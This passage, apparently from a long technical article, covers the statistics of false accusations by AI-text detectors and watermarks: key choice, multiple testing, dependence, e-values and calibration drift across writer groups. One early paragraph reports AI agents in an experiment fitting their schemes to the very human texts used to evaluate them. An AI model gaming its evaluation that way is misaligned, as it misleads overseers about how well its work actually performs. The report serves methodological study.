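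The check on 1.5 million documents probably provided most of the evidence. Even with perfect keys, the average p-value over 100 texts would vary between keys with a standard deviation of about 0.029. Fernandez and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.029 and 0.044, so much of the apparent difference between keys is noise. A key with a green share of 50.5% would give an average p-value of about 0.46 on texts of 200 tokens. That is only 1.4 standard deviations below the expected 0.5, so a test on 100 such texts would often miss it.

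A platform would do better to measure the green share directly on a large collection of text in each language it serves. Over a million tokens, the margin of error is roughly 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the drift in the example. Even a check of 1.5 million documents that produced no false flags would support a false-flag rate of about two in a million, but not one in a billion.

The key must also be chosen on different texts from those used to check it. In an early version of the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the AI agents could see the human texts that would test their schemes. One agent adjusted its p-values so that only four of those texts fell below its cut-off, and recorded in its notes that this left a margin of one text. Another chose the key that caught the most watermarked text in the evaluation. Its scheme caught 100% of paraphrased replies with that key, but only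 92% with the worst of five other keys. A company that reports results for its favourite key could mislead itself in the same way.

Using several keys makes the error rate depend less on any one of them. Some of the agents' schemes draw a key at random from a small pool for each reply, and the detector tries every key in the pool. With six keys, each tested at α/6, the overall false positive rate is at most the average of what the six would have contributed, so one key with an unusually high rate has less effect. The division by six is necessary. When Wang and Li tried six models' vocabularies on each text without such a correction, the false positive rate was close to that of six independent tests.

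Screening keys on human text weakens the claim that a watermark's null distribution is known, because the operator then relies partly on a sample, as the operator of a trained detector does. But the watermark operator already knows the distribution's shape and needs the sample only to detect a slight bias in it.

Some newer watermarks rely entirely on human samples. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in words in flexible order instead of from left to right. The watermark marks the meaning of short passages instead of individual tokens, so that it can survive paraphrasing. The key defines a set of secret directions in a numerical representation of meaning, and the detector measures how closely the passages line up with them.

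No simple formula gives the scores of human texts under this watermark, because what people write about is not random. Ma and colleagues therefore compare each text with 10,000 human-written news passages of similar length. They score those passages with the key in use, so the error rate applies to that key rather than to an average over keys, at least for writing that resembles the news passages. But as with a trained detector, the p-values have a minimum, here about one in 10,000, and the correction for trying several passage lengths raises it further. The human texts they used to measure false positives were also news, although they tested the watermark on answers to financial questions and general instructions. A person who writes about finance may need to be compared with different human texts.

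### Human authors whose text carries a real watermark

Even with a perfect key, authors can be falsely accused when their text really does contain a watermark, as it does after Claude translates their writing. Fernandez and colleagues had a small language model reword a passage from *A Christmas Carol*. The new version kept Dickens's scene, his argument and much of his sentence structure, but its p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, low enough for a detector with α set at one in 10,000 to flag it.

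The same thing happens when an author uses AI for permitted editing. Wang and Li found that a model taking part in their shared scheme puts the watermark into whatever it rewrites. After one such model rewrote a set of machine-written texts, a randomly chosen rewrite scored higher than a randomly chosen human text 98.9% of the time. The model would mark a human-written original in the same way.

A watermark test can detect even light editing if the text is long enough. Suppose a model copies most of an author's text and freely chooses only a fifth of the tokens, and 65% of those are green. The green share of the whole text is then 53%, and the average z-score is 0.06√T, where T is the number of tokens. At 1,000 tokens this is 1.9, which no strict test would flag. At 10,000 tokens it is 6, with a p-value of about one in a billion. So a student who had a whole thesis lightly polished could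 produce stronger statistical evidence than one who had a chatbot write a short essay. If the rules allow polishing, the p-value does not indicate whether the student broke them.

Quoting watermarked text has much the same effect. A journalist's 1,000-token article that quotes 200 tokens from a watermarked chatbot also has a green share of 53% and an average z-score of 1.9. If the quotation makes up half the article, the average rises to 4.7, with a p-value of about one in a million. The operator can avoid this by removing quoted passages before the test, if it can recognise them. A detector that searches for marked passages within a document, as TextSeal's does, is more likely to find a long quotation, because the human text around it no longer dilutes the signal. But it also shows the reader where the mark is, which may be enough to clear the author.

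Gloaguen and colleagues write that nobody should use a watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision. That advice still applies with better keys and stricter thresholds, because they reduce only the flags that arise by chance. A correct p-value also does not protect an author against a forged watermark.

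## What happens when the tests are not independent?

Correct p-values limit how often a detector flags any given human-written document, but whether the false flags occur singly or in clusters depends on how the documents in the batch are related.

With m human documents, the operator should expect mα false flags on average, whether or not the tests are independent. The Bonferroni procedure also keeps its guarantee. Dependence does change how much the count varies around that average, and it can undermine the guarantees of FDR procedures whose proofs assume independence.

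Suppose an operator screens two batches of a million human-written documents each at α = 1 in 100,000. The documents in the first batch are independent. The second batch consists of 1,000 unrelated groups of 1,000 near-copies, such as letters based on the same template, and all the documents in a group get the same score.

| | Independent documents | 1,000 groups of 1,000 near-copies |
|---|---|---|
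| Expected false flags | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the count | 3.2 | 100 |
| Chance of no false flags | 0.005% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | 0.2% | 1% |

The batch of near-copies usually produces no false flags, but about once in a hundred screenings the detector falsely flags a thousand people at once. Its FWER is only 1%, compared with 99.995% for the independent documents, although both batches average the same number of false flags. Past results are also less informative, because an operator who checked 50 screenings of near-copies would find no false flags 61% of the time and might conclude that the detector makes no mistakes.

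Benjamini–Hochberg still keeps the FDR at or below 1% under this kind of dependence. With a target of 1% and a million documents, it flags a group of 1,000 documents with identical p-values if those p-values are at most 1,000 × 0.01/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. That is also the limit for a single document in a batch of 1,000, so the procedure treats each group as one document. If humans wrote all million documents, 99 screenings in 100 would produce no flags, and the other would falsely flag at least 1,000 documents.

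An operator who can recognise the copies could test one document from each group. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would then allow a threshold of 5 in 100,000 instead of 5 in 100 million, which would catch much more watermarked text. But if the operator extends each flag to the whole group, a single error still leads to a thousand false accusations.

### Where the dependence comes from

A watermark operator usually tests every document with the same key. If two human texts contain the same phrase, its tokens are green in both or in neither, so across keys their green counts tend to rise and fall together. For long texts, whose counts are roughly normal, such positive correlation is enough for Benjamini–Hochberg to control the FDR. (Green lists of a fixed size also create some very slight negative correlations, so the condition holds only approximately.)

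The FDR is then an average over keys. In the earlier batch of a million documents, 20,000 of them watermarked, the procedure flagged 158 human documents at a target FDR of 1%. With a key that doubled the false positive rate at the cut-off, it would flag about 320 human documents, and the FDR would be about 2%.

An author's habits of style similarly make the scores of that author's texts dependent. Suppose a trained detector's scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between human texts by the same person. At α = 1%, a false flag on one text raises the chance of a false flag on the person's next text from 1% to about 13%. Benjamini–Hochberg also controls the FDR in this model, but real detector scores need not follow it. The FDR also doesn't measure how the errors are divided among authors.

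Tests that use the same calibration set are not independent. If the set happens to contain too few high-scoring human texts, every new human document gets a p-value that is too small. Suppose an operator uses 9,999 calibration documents to screen a million human-written documents at α = 0.1%. The expected number of false flags is 1,000. With independent tests, the standard deviation would be about 32, but the shared calibration set raises it to about 320.

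Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that p-values from a shared calibration set satisfy positive regression dependence, so Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR. A small p-value for one human document suggests that the calibration scores are unusually low, which makes small p-values for the others more likely. The proof assumes that the documents are independent apart from the shared calibration set, so it does not cover a batch full of copies or of texts by a few authors.

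### A counterexample for two-sided tests

In July 2026, Dobriban published a proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when tests are two-sided and their scores are correlated and normally distributed. A two-sided test counts both unusually high and unusually low scores as evidence. Statisticians had believed for twenty years that the procedure stayed within its target in this setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof after about 90 minutes of reasoning, and Dobriban checked it.

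In the counterexample, the null hypothesis is true for 96% of the tests, and all the scores depend on one hidden factor. When that factor is strongly negative, the scores of the real effects rise, so the procedure flags more of them and loosens its cut-off. At the same time, the scores of the true nulls fall, and a two-sided test also counts very low scores as evidence against the null. The cut-off therefore loosens just when more of the true nulls look extreme.

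The excess over the target is small. With a target of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04% once the number of tests is large enough, compared with 0.96% if the tests were independent. In simulations, the FDR was about 1.036% with 20,000 tests, and the results for 5,000 and 10,000 tests were compatible with 1%. Dobriban leaves open how large the excess can become in other models.

AI-text detectors normally flag only high scores, so the falling scores of the true nulls would cause no false flags, and the counterexample does not apply to them. The guarantee still holds for one-sided tests without negative correlations, but it does not cover cases where human documents tend to score high when machine-written ones score low. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction covers those cases, but it is severe, and the excess it corrects may be tiny.

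### Many keys and many passages

An operator can also run many tests on one document. For example, to trace spam to an account, a provider could give each user a separate watermark key. The detector then tries every key and keeps the highest score. If each of K keys has a false positive rate of α, the chance that a human text matches at least one can be as high as Kα.

In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) measured this effect with a small chatbot. The false positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 possible users to 29.5% with 2,000. These rates are high because Fu and Russell tuned the detector's threshold on sample texts instead of fixing a low α in advance.

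Their remedy uses part of the text to show that it is watermarked and the rest to identify the user. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which purpose each token serves. The detector first tests for the shared signal, which needs only one key, and tries to identify the user only if that test succeeds. In their main experiment, with 1,000 possible users, this reduced the false positive rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. It also reduced the share of texts for which the system gave a completely correct answer, including the right user, from 75.4% to 71.5%.

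A provider with exact p-values can instead divide α by the number of keys. With a million users, keeping the overall false positive rate at one in a billion requires a rate of one in 10¹⁵ for each key. Catching 95% of texts with 65% green tokens would then take about 1,000 tokens per text instead of 640, too many for a short post.

Searching a document for watermarked passages multiplies the tests in the same way. A text of 10,000 tokens contains 9,801 windows of 200 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 199 tokens, so their scores are almost the same. Dividing α by 9,801 is therefore safe but stricter than necessary.

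Choosing the most suspicious passage and then testing it as if it had been chosen in advance makes false accusations more likely. In a simple example from *FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a detector reads human text until it meets a token with a p-value of at most h, and then reports that p-value. The reported p-value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and h. If h is 1%, it will be 0.1% or less 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as it should be.

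The same problem arises with trained detectors when an operator scores the opening of an essay, then a longer extract, and then tries another detector. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) propose two solutions in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. The first divides α among all the combinations of extract length and detector that the operator might use. With four lengths and three detectors, each of the twelve tests gets α/12. At α = 1%, the operator then needs at least 1,199 calibration documents to be able to flag any text.

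The second solution needs only 99 calibration documents. The operator fixes the whole sequence of checks in advance, including how each result determines the next check, and runs it to the end on every calibration document. Each document's highest score becomes its calibration score. For a new document, the operator compares the highest score so far with the calibration scores and can stop early, because further checks could only raise that highest score. The calibration documents cannot influence which check comes next. Mandap and colleagues do not report experiments on power. Their guarantee covers one document at a time, so an operator who screens a batch still has to correct for its size.

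### Repeated looks at a growing text

A platform may want to test a text while someone is still adding to it, or stop reading a long document once the evidence is strong enough. If it applies a test with a 1% false positive rate after 100 tokens and again after 200, the chance of a false flag is about 1.7%. If it keeps testing at 1% as the text grows, a false flag eventually becomes certain, because random variation will push the score over the threshold.

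In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) compared standard watermark tests with sequential methods, which are designed for repeated testing, on texts of up to 700 tokens. When they tested after every token, the false positive rates of the standard tests quickly rose far above the target, while those of the sequential methods stayed within it.

These methods use e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value can be read as the money left after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an e-value reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α, so an e-value of 100,000 allows a flag at α = 1 in 100,000.

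For the Gumbel-max watermark, Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026) give a particularly simple construction in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*. It starts from the usual score for each token, Z = −ln(1 − r), which has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in human text. The detector chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 and gives each token the e-value

E = (1 − λ)e^(λZ).

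Its average in human text is the integral of (1 − λ)e^(λz)e^(−z) over all positive z, which is exactly 1. If the tokens' secret numbers are independent, the product of the e-values also averages 1. After t tokens with a total score S, it is

M = (1 − λ)ᵗ e^(λS).

This running product is an e-process. In betting terms, the detector stakes its whole balance again on each new token.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the text becomes (Ville's inequality). A bettor who stops as soon as the balance reaches 1/α still has an average balance of at most 1 on stopping, because no stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit. Markov's inequality then gives the bound of α. The platform can therefore check M after every token and stop whenever it likes.

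### What sequential testing costs

Suppose a text of 100 tokens has a total score of 150, the average for a watermarked text if the model gave every chosen token a probability of one half. The fixed-length test gives a p-value of 5.9 in a million. With λ set to one third, the best value for this average, M is about 12,750. By Ville's inequality, human text has at most a 7.8 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching that value. This bound is about 13 times the fixed-length p-value. At the same average score, the e-process would need about 127 tokens to match that p-value.

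A poor choice of λ does more harm. If λ is one third, M tends to shrink unless the average score is above about 1.22. In the example, M would therefore tend to shrink if fewer than 43% of the tokens were watermarked and the rest were human. With a smaller λ, the test would detect such a text but accumulate evidence more slowly on a fully watermarked one. Luo and colleagues either estimate λ from earlier tokens or average the e-processes for several values of λ. Estimating λ keeps the guarantee because the λ for each token depends only on the tokens before it, and averaging keeps it because the average of several e-values is also an e-value.

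Averaging also lets a detector test several providers' keys. It can average the e-values from ten keys and apply the usual threshold of 1/α. If one key matches strongly, the average is at least a tenth of that key's e-value, so the test is about as strict as one that divides α by ten.

A fixed λ also helps protect long human-written documents from false flags. Suppose an unlucky key raises the average score of human text from 1 to 1.01. This shifts the z-score by the same amount as a green share of 50.5%, which led a fixed-length test at α = 0.1% to flag more than half of all human-written books. If the scores are still independent and exponential, an e-process with λ at one third would falsely flag at most 0.14% of human texts of any length, because the small bias is not enough to make M grow. A method that keeps lowering λ to fit the data would lose this protection.

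In practice, the loss of power can be modest. Su and colleagues recommend averaging two e-processes, which detected watermarks in text from a small open model, OPT-1.3B, about as well as the standard tests did. At a low temperature, the average sometimes did better because many tokens were nearly certain to appear and added only noise to the standard scores. Replacing 10% to 50% of the tokens after the first 50 reduced the power of every method.

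The guarantee still depends on the secret numbers being random and independent in human text. Repeated phrases violate this assumption, so the detector has to skip them here too.

### Controlling the FDR under any dependence

E-values also solve the problem of dependence between documents. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for them in 2022, called e-BH. For m documents and a target FDR of q, it works as follows:

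1. Calculate an e-value for each document and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk).
3. Flag the k documents with the largest e-values, or none if no such k exists.

If the procedure flags k documents, each human document among them adds 1/k to the false share. Its e-value is at least m/(qk), so 1/k is at most its e-value times q/m. The false share is therefore at most q/m times the sum of all the human documents' e-values. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, so with m₀ human documents, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the documents are not independent, so the proof still holds when documents share a template, an author or a key.

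This protection makes the cut-off stricter. To flag 16,000 documents out of a million at a target of 1%, e-BH requires an e-value of 6,250. With texts of 100 tokens, the Gumbel-max watermark and λ at one third, that means a total score of about 148, compared with about 140 for ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg. About 1.2 in 100,000 human texts would score at least 148, compared with 16 in 100,000 for 140. In this example, e-BH is therefore about as strict as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, but it also lets the operator stop reading at any time.

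Trained detectors benefit less. An operator can convert a p-value p into an e-value with one of several formulas that Su and colleagues list, such as 1/√p − 1. With 9,999 calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value is one in 10,000, which this formula converts to an e-value of 99. At a target FDR of 1%, e-BH never flags a document with an e-value below 100, even when it flags every document in the batch, so an operator using this formula could not flag any document.

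*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (September 2026) tested e-BH on watermarked text. Each of its 500 runs drew 500 texts from one of five pools, in which a fifth of the texts carried the Gumbel-max watermark. OPT-1.3B generated the texts, which were 200 to 1,200 tokens long. The detector read one token at a time and could choose which text to read next. Each token multiplied its text's e-value by 0.75 + 0.25Z, which also averages 1 when there is no watermark.

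At the target FDR of 10%, flagging a single text required an e-value of 5,000, but flagging 100 texts required an e-value of only 50 for each. Once the detector flagged a text, that text stayed flagged, because the detector stopped reading it and further flags could only lower the cut-off.

The paper's method, which prioritized promising texts but also sampled uncertain ones, found substantially more watermarked texts than random reading did for the same number of tokens. Always reading the text with the strongest evidence worked better at first because it quickly found the easy cases, but this advantage faded. The proof limits the FDR to 10% wherever the operator stops. Allowing one flag in ten to be wrong would be far too loose if flags lead to accusations.

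### Finding the watermarked passages

A watermark in a thesis may come from one quoted paragraph, so an author needs to know which passages appear to be watermarked. Three papers from October and November 2026 address this problem, each with a different guarantee.

*FissionGuard* searches for passages in which the share of watermarked tokens exceeds a chosen limit, such as 25%. It splits each token's p-value into two values so that it doesn't find a passage and test it with the same evidence. To do this, the detector converts the p-value to a normal score and combines it with random noise in two different ways. In text without a watermark, the two results are independent. The detector uses the first set of values to choose where a passage begins and ends, and only then uses the second set to test that passage.

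A passage can contain strong evidence and still be below the limit. The test therefore ignores the strongest 25% of the tokens and checks whether the rest still show a watermark. An online procedure then decides whether to report the passage, keeping the expected share of wrongly reported passages at or below the target.

Wei and colleagues tested this on texts of 4,096 tokens from two open models, with four arrangements of watermarked and unmarked text. The measured FDR was between 0.2% and 0.7% across the eight combinations, against a target of 10%. The method reported 89% to 97% of the selected passages that were truly above the limit. A simpler method, which used odd-numbered tokens to find passages and even-numbered ones to test them, reported 74% to 94%. When the detector used the same p-values to find and test passages, 18% to 37% of its reports were wrong.

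These results came from easy conditions, because the models ran at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, where word choice varies widely and the watermark is strong. Power can also drop sharply when the claim is more demanding. In a simulation with 75% of the tokens marked at random positions, raising the limit from 25% to 50% cut the share of qualifying passages reported from 91% to 0.2%. The guarantee allows watermarked tokens to depend on one another, but it requires the secret numbers at the unmarked positions to be independent.

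*Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) presents a method that does not require passages to be independent. It divides the document into blocks before looking at any scores, calculates an e-value for each block and applies a version of e-BH that weights blocks by length. This keeps the expected share of reported tokens that lie in unwatermarked blocks within a chosen target. With a 5% target and a document of 10,000 tokens, a single block of 500 tokens needs an e-value of at least 400 to be reported, but four such blocks reported together need only 100 each.

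Their method also reduces computation because it first samples every block and then concentrates on the promising ones. In one test on Wikipedia text, it found 90% of the watermarked material after scoring 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method had to score about 90% of the tokens. Each token's e-value still has to be valid given the evidence already seen.

With both methods, the detector chooses the passages, but *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a reader choose them after seeing the scores. For any selection, the method gives a lower bound on the share of tokens that still carry the watermark. With α at 5%, all these bounds are correct at once with at least 95% probability, so the reader can keep changing the selection without a further correction.

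The method is based on closed testing, which in principle tests every set of tokens against the hypothesis that none of them is watermarked. Suppose a reader selects 100 tokens. If fewer than 30 of them were marked, at least one set of 71 would contain no marked tokens. If the procedure rejects the hypothesis for every set of 71, at least 30 of the selected tokens must be marked. A shortcut found by He and colleagues gives the same answer without running all these tests.

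They applied it to a 5,454-token report that combined a company's published account of a database failure with AI-written analysis. After light rewording, 2,008 of the 2,095 tokens in the AI-written sections still carried a usable signal. Heavier editing would lower the minimum even if a machine had written every sentence, so a low minimum does not show that a human wrote the passage. The method assumes that the scores of unmarked tokens are independent once the detector has skipped repeated contexts.

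The 95% applies to one document. If an operator used the method on 1,000 entirely human-written documents, the operator could expect up to 50 to contain some passage with a minimum above zero, and a reader searching for suspicious passages would probably find it. To keep the chance of any such error across the batch at 5%, the operator would have to set α at 5 in 100,000 for each document.

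## Is there a stable body of human writing to calibrate on?

A watermark test's error rate comes from random numbers that authors cannot see, while a trained detector's comes from a calibration set. The detector's rate therefore applies to new authors only if they write like the people in that set. Even then, calibration controls only the average error rate across authors.

### How an average hides a group

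Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 10% for 5% of authors and 0.1% for everyone else. Its average rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. If a million people each submit one human-written document, the detector falsely flags 5,950 documents. That 5% of authors wrote 5,000 of the flagged documents, or 84%.

A flag is also much weaker evidence against members of the small group. If AI wrote 2% of the documents in both groups and the detector catches 80% of them, 94% of the flags on the majority are correct, compared with only 14% of the flags on the small group.

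A larger calibration set with the same mix of authors would only measure the 0.6% more precisely. To find the problem, the operator has to know who belongs to the group and test enough of their writing. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 15 from the group, and the detector would flag one or two of them.

### Non-native writers

In the best-known example, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays on average, compared with 5.1% of the American ones, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recount in *Different Time, Different Language*. All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays.

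Liang's group blamed low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for a language model to predict. People with a limited vocabulary tend to use common words, as language models do. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, describes a test of this explanation. The detectors flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

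Detectors have improved since then. Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the American ones. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap.

A study of Czech essays found no consistent gap between native and non-native writers. Plagramme flagged two of 100 essays by non-native writers as AI-written, and one of 100 by native schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so. Czech has complicated word endings, and the learners' errors outweighed their simpler vocabulary, so their essays were less predictable than those of native speakers.

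The admissions essays provide the most encouraging evidence in English. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positive rates differed for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, and Pangram's wrongly flagged 0.3%. With so few false flags, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Applicants to an American master's programme may also write better English than most learners.

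Other recent tests did find gaps. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test of sixteen systems in which essays by English learners were more often labeled machine-written. *Who Writes What* (2025) used 67,000 texts and found that writers' proficiency and language environment affected the accuracy of nearly all detectors. The gap therefore seems to depend on the detector, the label and the writers' proficiency. An institution with many non-native writers should test its own detector on their work before relying on an average.

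### Edited, formal and unusual prose

Comparisons between groups of writers are hard to interpret because the groups may also write about different subjects. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing two versions of the same document. They took 135,389 texts by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays, from a company whose native-speaking editors had revised them. They ran 13 public detectors on each text before and after editing.

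The table gives false positive rates for five of the detectors on texts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Across all 13 detectors, the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates are partly due to the choice of cut-off, because Park and colleagues converted every score to a common scale and applied the same cut-off to all of them. The effect of editing is more informative. An operator who measured MAGE's error rate on edited papers and then screened unedited drafts by the same people would wrongly flag more than twice as many as expected. With Fast-DetectGPT, the operator would wrongly flag fewer than expected. The study had no native authors for comparison and did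 not test commercial detectors.

Detectors can also falsely flag native speakers who write formally. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) tested a public detector at a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on reference texts. The detector flagged 56% of formal essays by native-speaking students.

The likelihood ratio explains this. A detector that has mainly learned how predictable a text is uses something like the numerator, the text's probability under machine authorship, and ignores the denominator, its probability under human authorship. Formal prose is predictable, but that is weak evidence of AI use because many people write formally. Correcting the grammar of non-native essays also made them more predictable, and it raised their AI scores about three times as much as correcting fluent native writing did.

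Smirnov argues that this flaw is hard to remove because predictability is also what lets a detector recognise text from unfamiliar models. When one detector was set to catch 90% of such text, it also flagged 69% of formal human writing. None of the training methods or corrections Smirnov tried removed the flaw without weakening detection. However, the scores used by Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which measure predictability relative to what is normal in context, did not rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing.

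Some autistic writers have reported false accusations and suspect that their style is the cause. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. After they cut the posts to 300 words each, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and the forum is only a rough guide to whether an author is autistic. Evidence on other groups is sparse, although the *BAID* (2025) benchmark covers dialect, age and political leaning, among other dimensions.

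### Why old text is clean but ageing

Documents from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human-written, but they cannot show how people write now. Authors may pick up phrases from the AI text they read, or avoid features associated with it. One ghostwriter, for example, stopped using em dashes after detectors flagged her work.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compared 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with 336 from 2023 to 2025. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts but 14.9% and 8.9% of the newer ones, respectively. Pangram's rate for newer abstracts was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the style of theology alone cannot explain the difference.

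Many of the recent authors had probably used AI, but nobody knows which ones, so some of the flags could be errors caused by changes in human writing. Counts of words that AI models favour, such as "delve", have the same problem. Such a word may become more common because models write more sentences or because people have adopted it.

Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detector scores less after 2022. For MAGE, the average change shrank by about three quarters. They suggest that contemporary writing increasingly resembles the text on which developers train detectors. But writers who polished their drafts with AI before sending them to an editor would produce the same result. Al Ali and colleagues found no significant change in the predictability of Czech-language thesis abstracts between 2020–2021 and 2023–2025. The evidence that unaided human writing has become more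 like AI writing is therefore weak, though even a small shift would matter.

If human scores are normally distributed and their average rises by half a standard deviation after calibration, a false positive rate of 1% becomes 3.4%, a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, and a rate of one in 10,000 becomes 6.4 in 10,000. Stricter thresholds still produce fewer false flags, but their actual rates exceed the stated rates by a larger factor.

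Recent documents would solve the ageing problem, but some of them may be undisclosed AI writing. If 5% of a new calibration set is machine text and it all scores above the human text, a threshold that flags the top 1% of the set lies among the machine texts, so the detector catches only about a fifth of AI writing. This contamination reduces the detector's power but does not increase false accusations, whereas an outdated calibration set may.

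### Short texts

Length is another way in which new documents can differ from the calibration set, because scores vary more on shorter texts. Janga and Zhan derive the effect for a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z_α √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A 1% rate becomes 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter.

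In their tests, a Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% at 10 tokens, while a threshold for a simpler score based on word probabilities flagged only 1%.

Using a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to about 5% at every length. But each length class must contain passages of similar length. When Janga and Zhan used one Binoculars threshold for all passages from 10 to 100 tokens, it flagged 10.6% of the shortest human passages and 1.4% of the longest.

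Different kinds of text can be flagged at very different rates even when the passages are the same length. At 50 tokens, one threshold based on word probabilities flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, although its average rate over the whole collection was about 5%.

A better threshold cannot make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars detected 59% of machine-written passages of 200 tokens, 22% of those of 50 tokens and 11% of those of 10.

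### When the rules allow some AI help

If a school lets students correct their grammar with AI, the null hypothesis should be that an essay contains no more AI help than the rules permit, not that it contains none. A false positive is then a flag on a student who followed the rules.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, an AI model improved the prose of the older abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, but a journal that permits such polishing would have to count all of those flags as false positives. When another program rewrote the AI versions to evade detection, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Authors who openly use AI as the journal permits could therefore face a higher risk of being flagged than those who try to hide their AI use.

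Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, propose calibrating on essays that include the permitted level of AI help. A teacher takes essays from earlier classes, has an AI edit each one as the rules allow, and uses the edited essays' watermark scores as the calibration set for conformal p-values.

One simulation used 8,884 essays by non-native speakers and 385 by native speakers. Two small open models edited the essays in seven ways, from correcting only grammar to expanding them into complete essays. At α = 5%, the original watermark test flagged 4% of unedited essays and 25.5% of those with only grammar correction. Calibrating on grammar-corrected essays kept the average false positive rate at about 5% or below.

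The method works well when the rules are strict and the violation is large. When students could use AI only for grammar, the method caught nearly all essays that AI had expanded, even with 30 calibration essays. It caught fewer than half of those in which AI had fixed awkward sentences as well as grammar. In another test with 30 calibration essays, allowing AI to improve transitions reduced the share of expanded essays caught from 99.9% to 68%.

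In the simulation, the AI edited each finished essay once, but students may use several tools as they write. Watermark strength varies between models, so a threshold based on one model may be wrong for another. An AI also makes more corrections to a non-native writer's essay, which leaves a stronger watermark even though the student followed the same rule.

### Estimating the null from the batch itself

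In 2004, Bradley Efron proposed a different way to handle an unreliable null distribution. When an analyst runs thousands of tests and the null hypothesis is true for most of them, the analyst can estimate the null distribution from the scores themselves. The analyst fits a normal curve to the central part of the scores and measures unusual results against that curve, which Efron called an empirical null.

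For AI detection, the curve would describe people writing now, on the same assignment. If most authors used some permitted AI help, the curve would include its effect. This requires no old calibration set, but the null hypothesis should be true for at least about 90% of the documents.

A simple version estimates the centre of the curve from the median score and its width from the middle half of the scores. Suppose human scores are normally distributed, and machine scores average four standard deviations higher with the same spread. At α = 0.1%, a detector using the true human distribution catches 82% of machine texts. If machines wrote 2% of the batch, the estimated curve is slightly too wide and the detector catches 79%. If they wrote 20%, the curve is 50% too wide and the detector catches about 17%. Above 25%, the upper quartile falls among the machine texts, and this way of fitting the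 curve no longer works.

Some batches may already be past that point. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written. If those applicants averaged 2.3 such essays out of five, as AI users did in the previous two cycles, GPTZero classified about a quarter of all the essays as AI-written.

In this example, a growing share of AI text makes the test too lenient, which does not harm human authors. But an empirical null treats the majority's style as normal. A small group of human writers with unusually high scores has little effect on the centre of the distribution, so the test may wrongly flag their writing as AI text.

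Liu treats AI authorship as the null hypothesis and estimates only the centre of the null distribution, using AI texts from other subject areas. This increased power, but the observed false discovery rate for one score rose to about 22% with two of the four language models, above the 20% target.

### What a mismatch does to the guarantee

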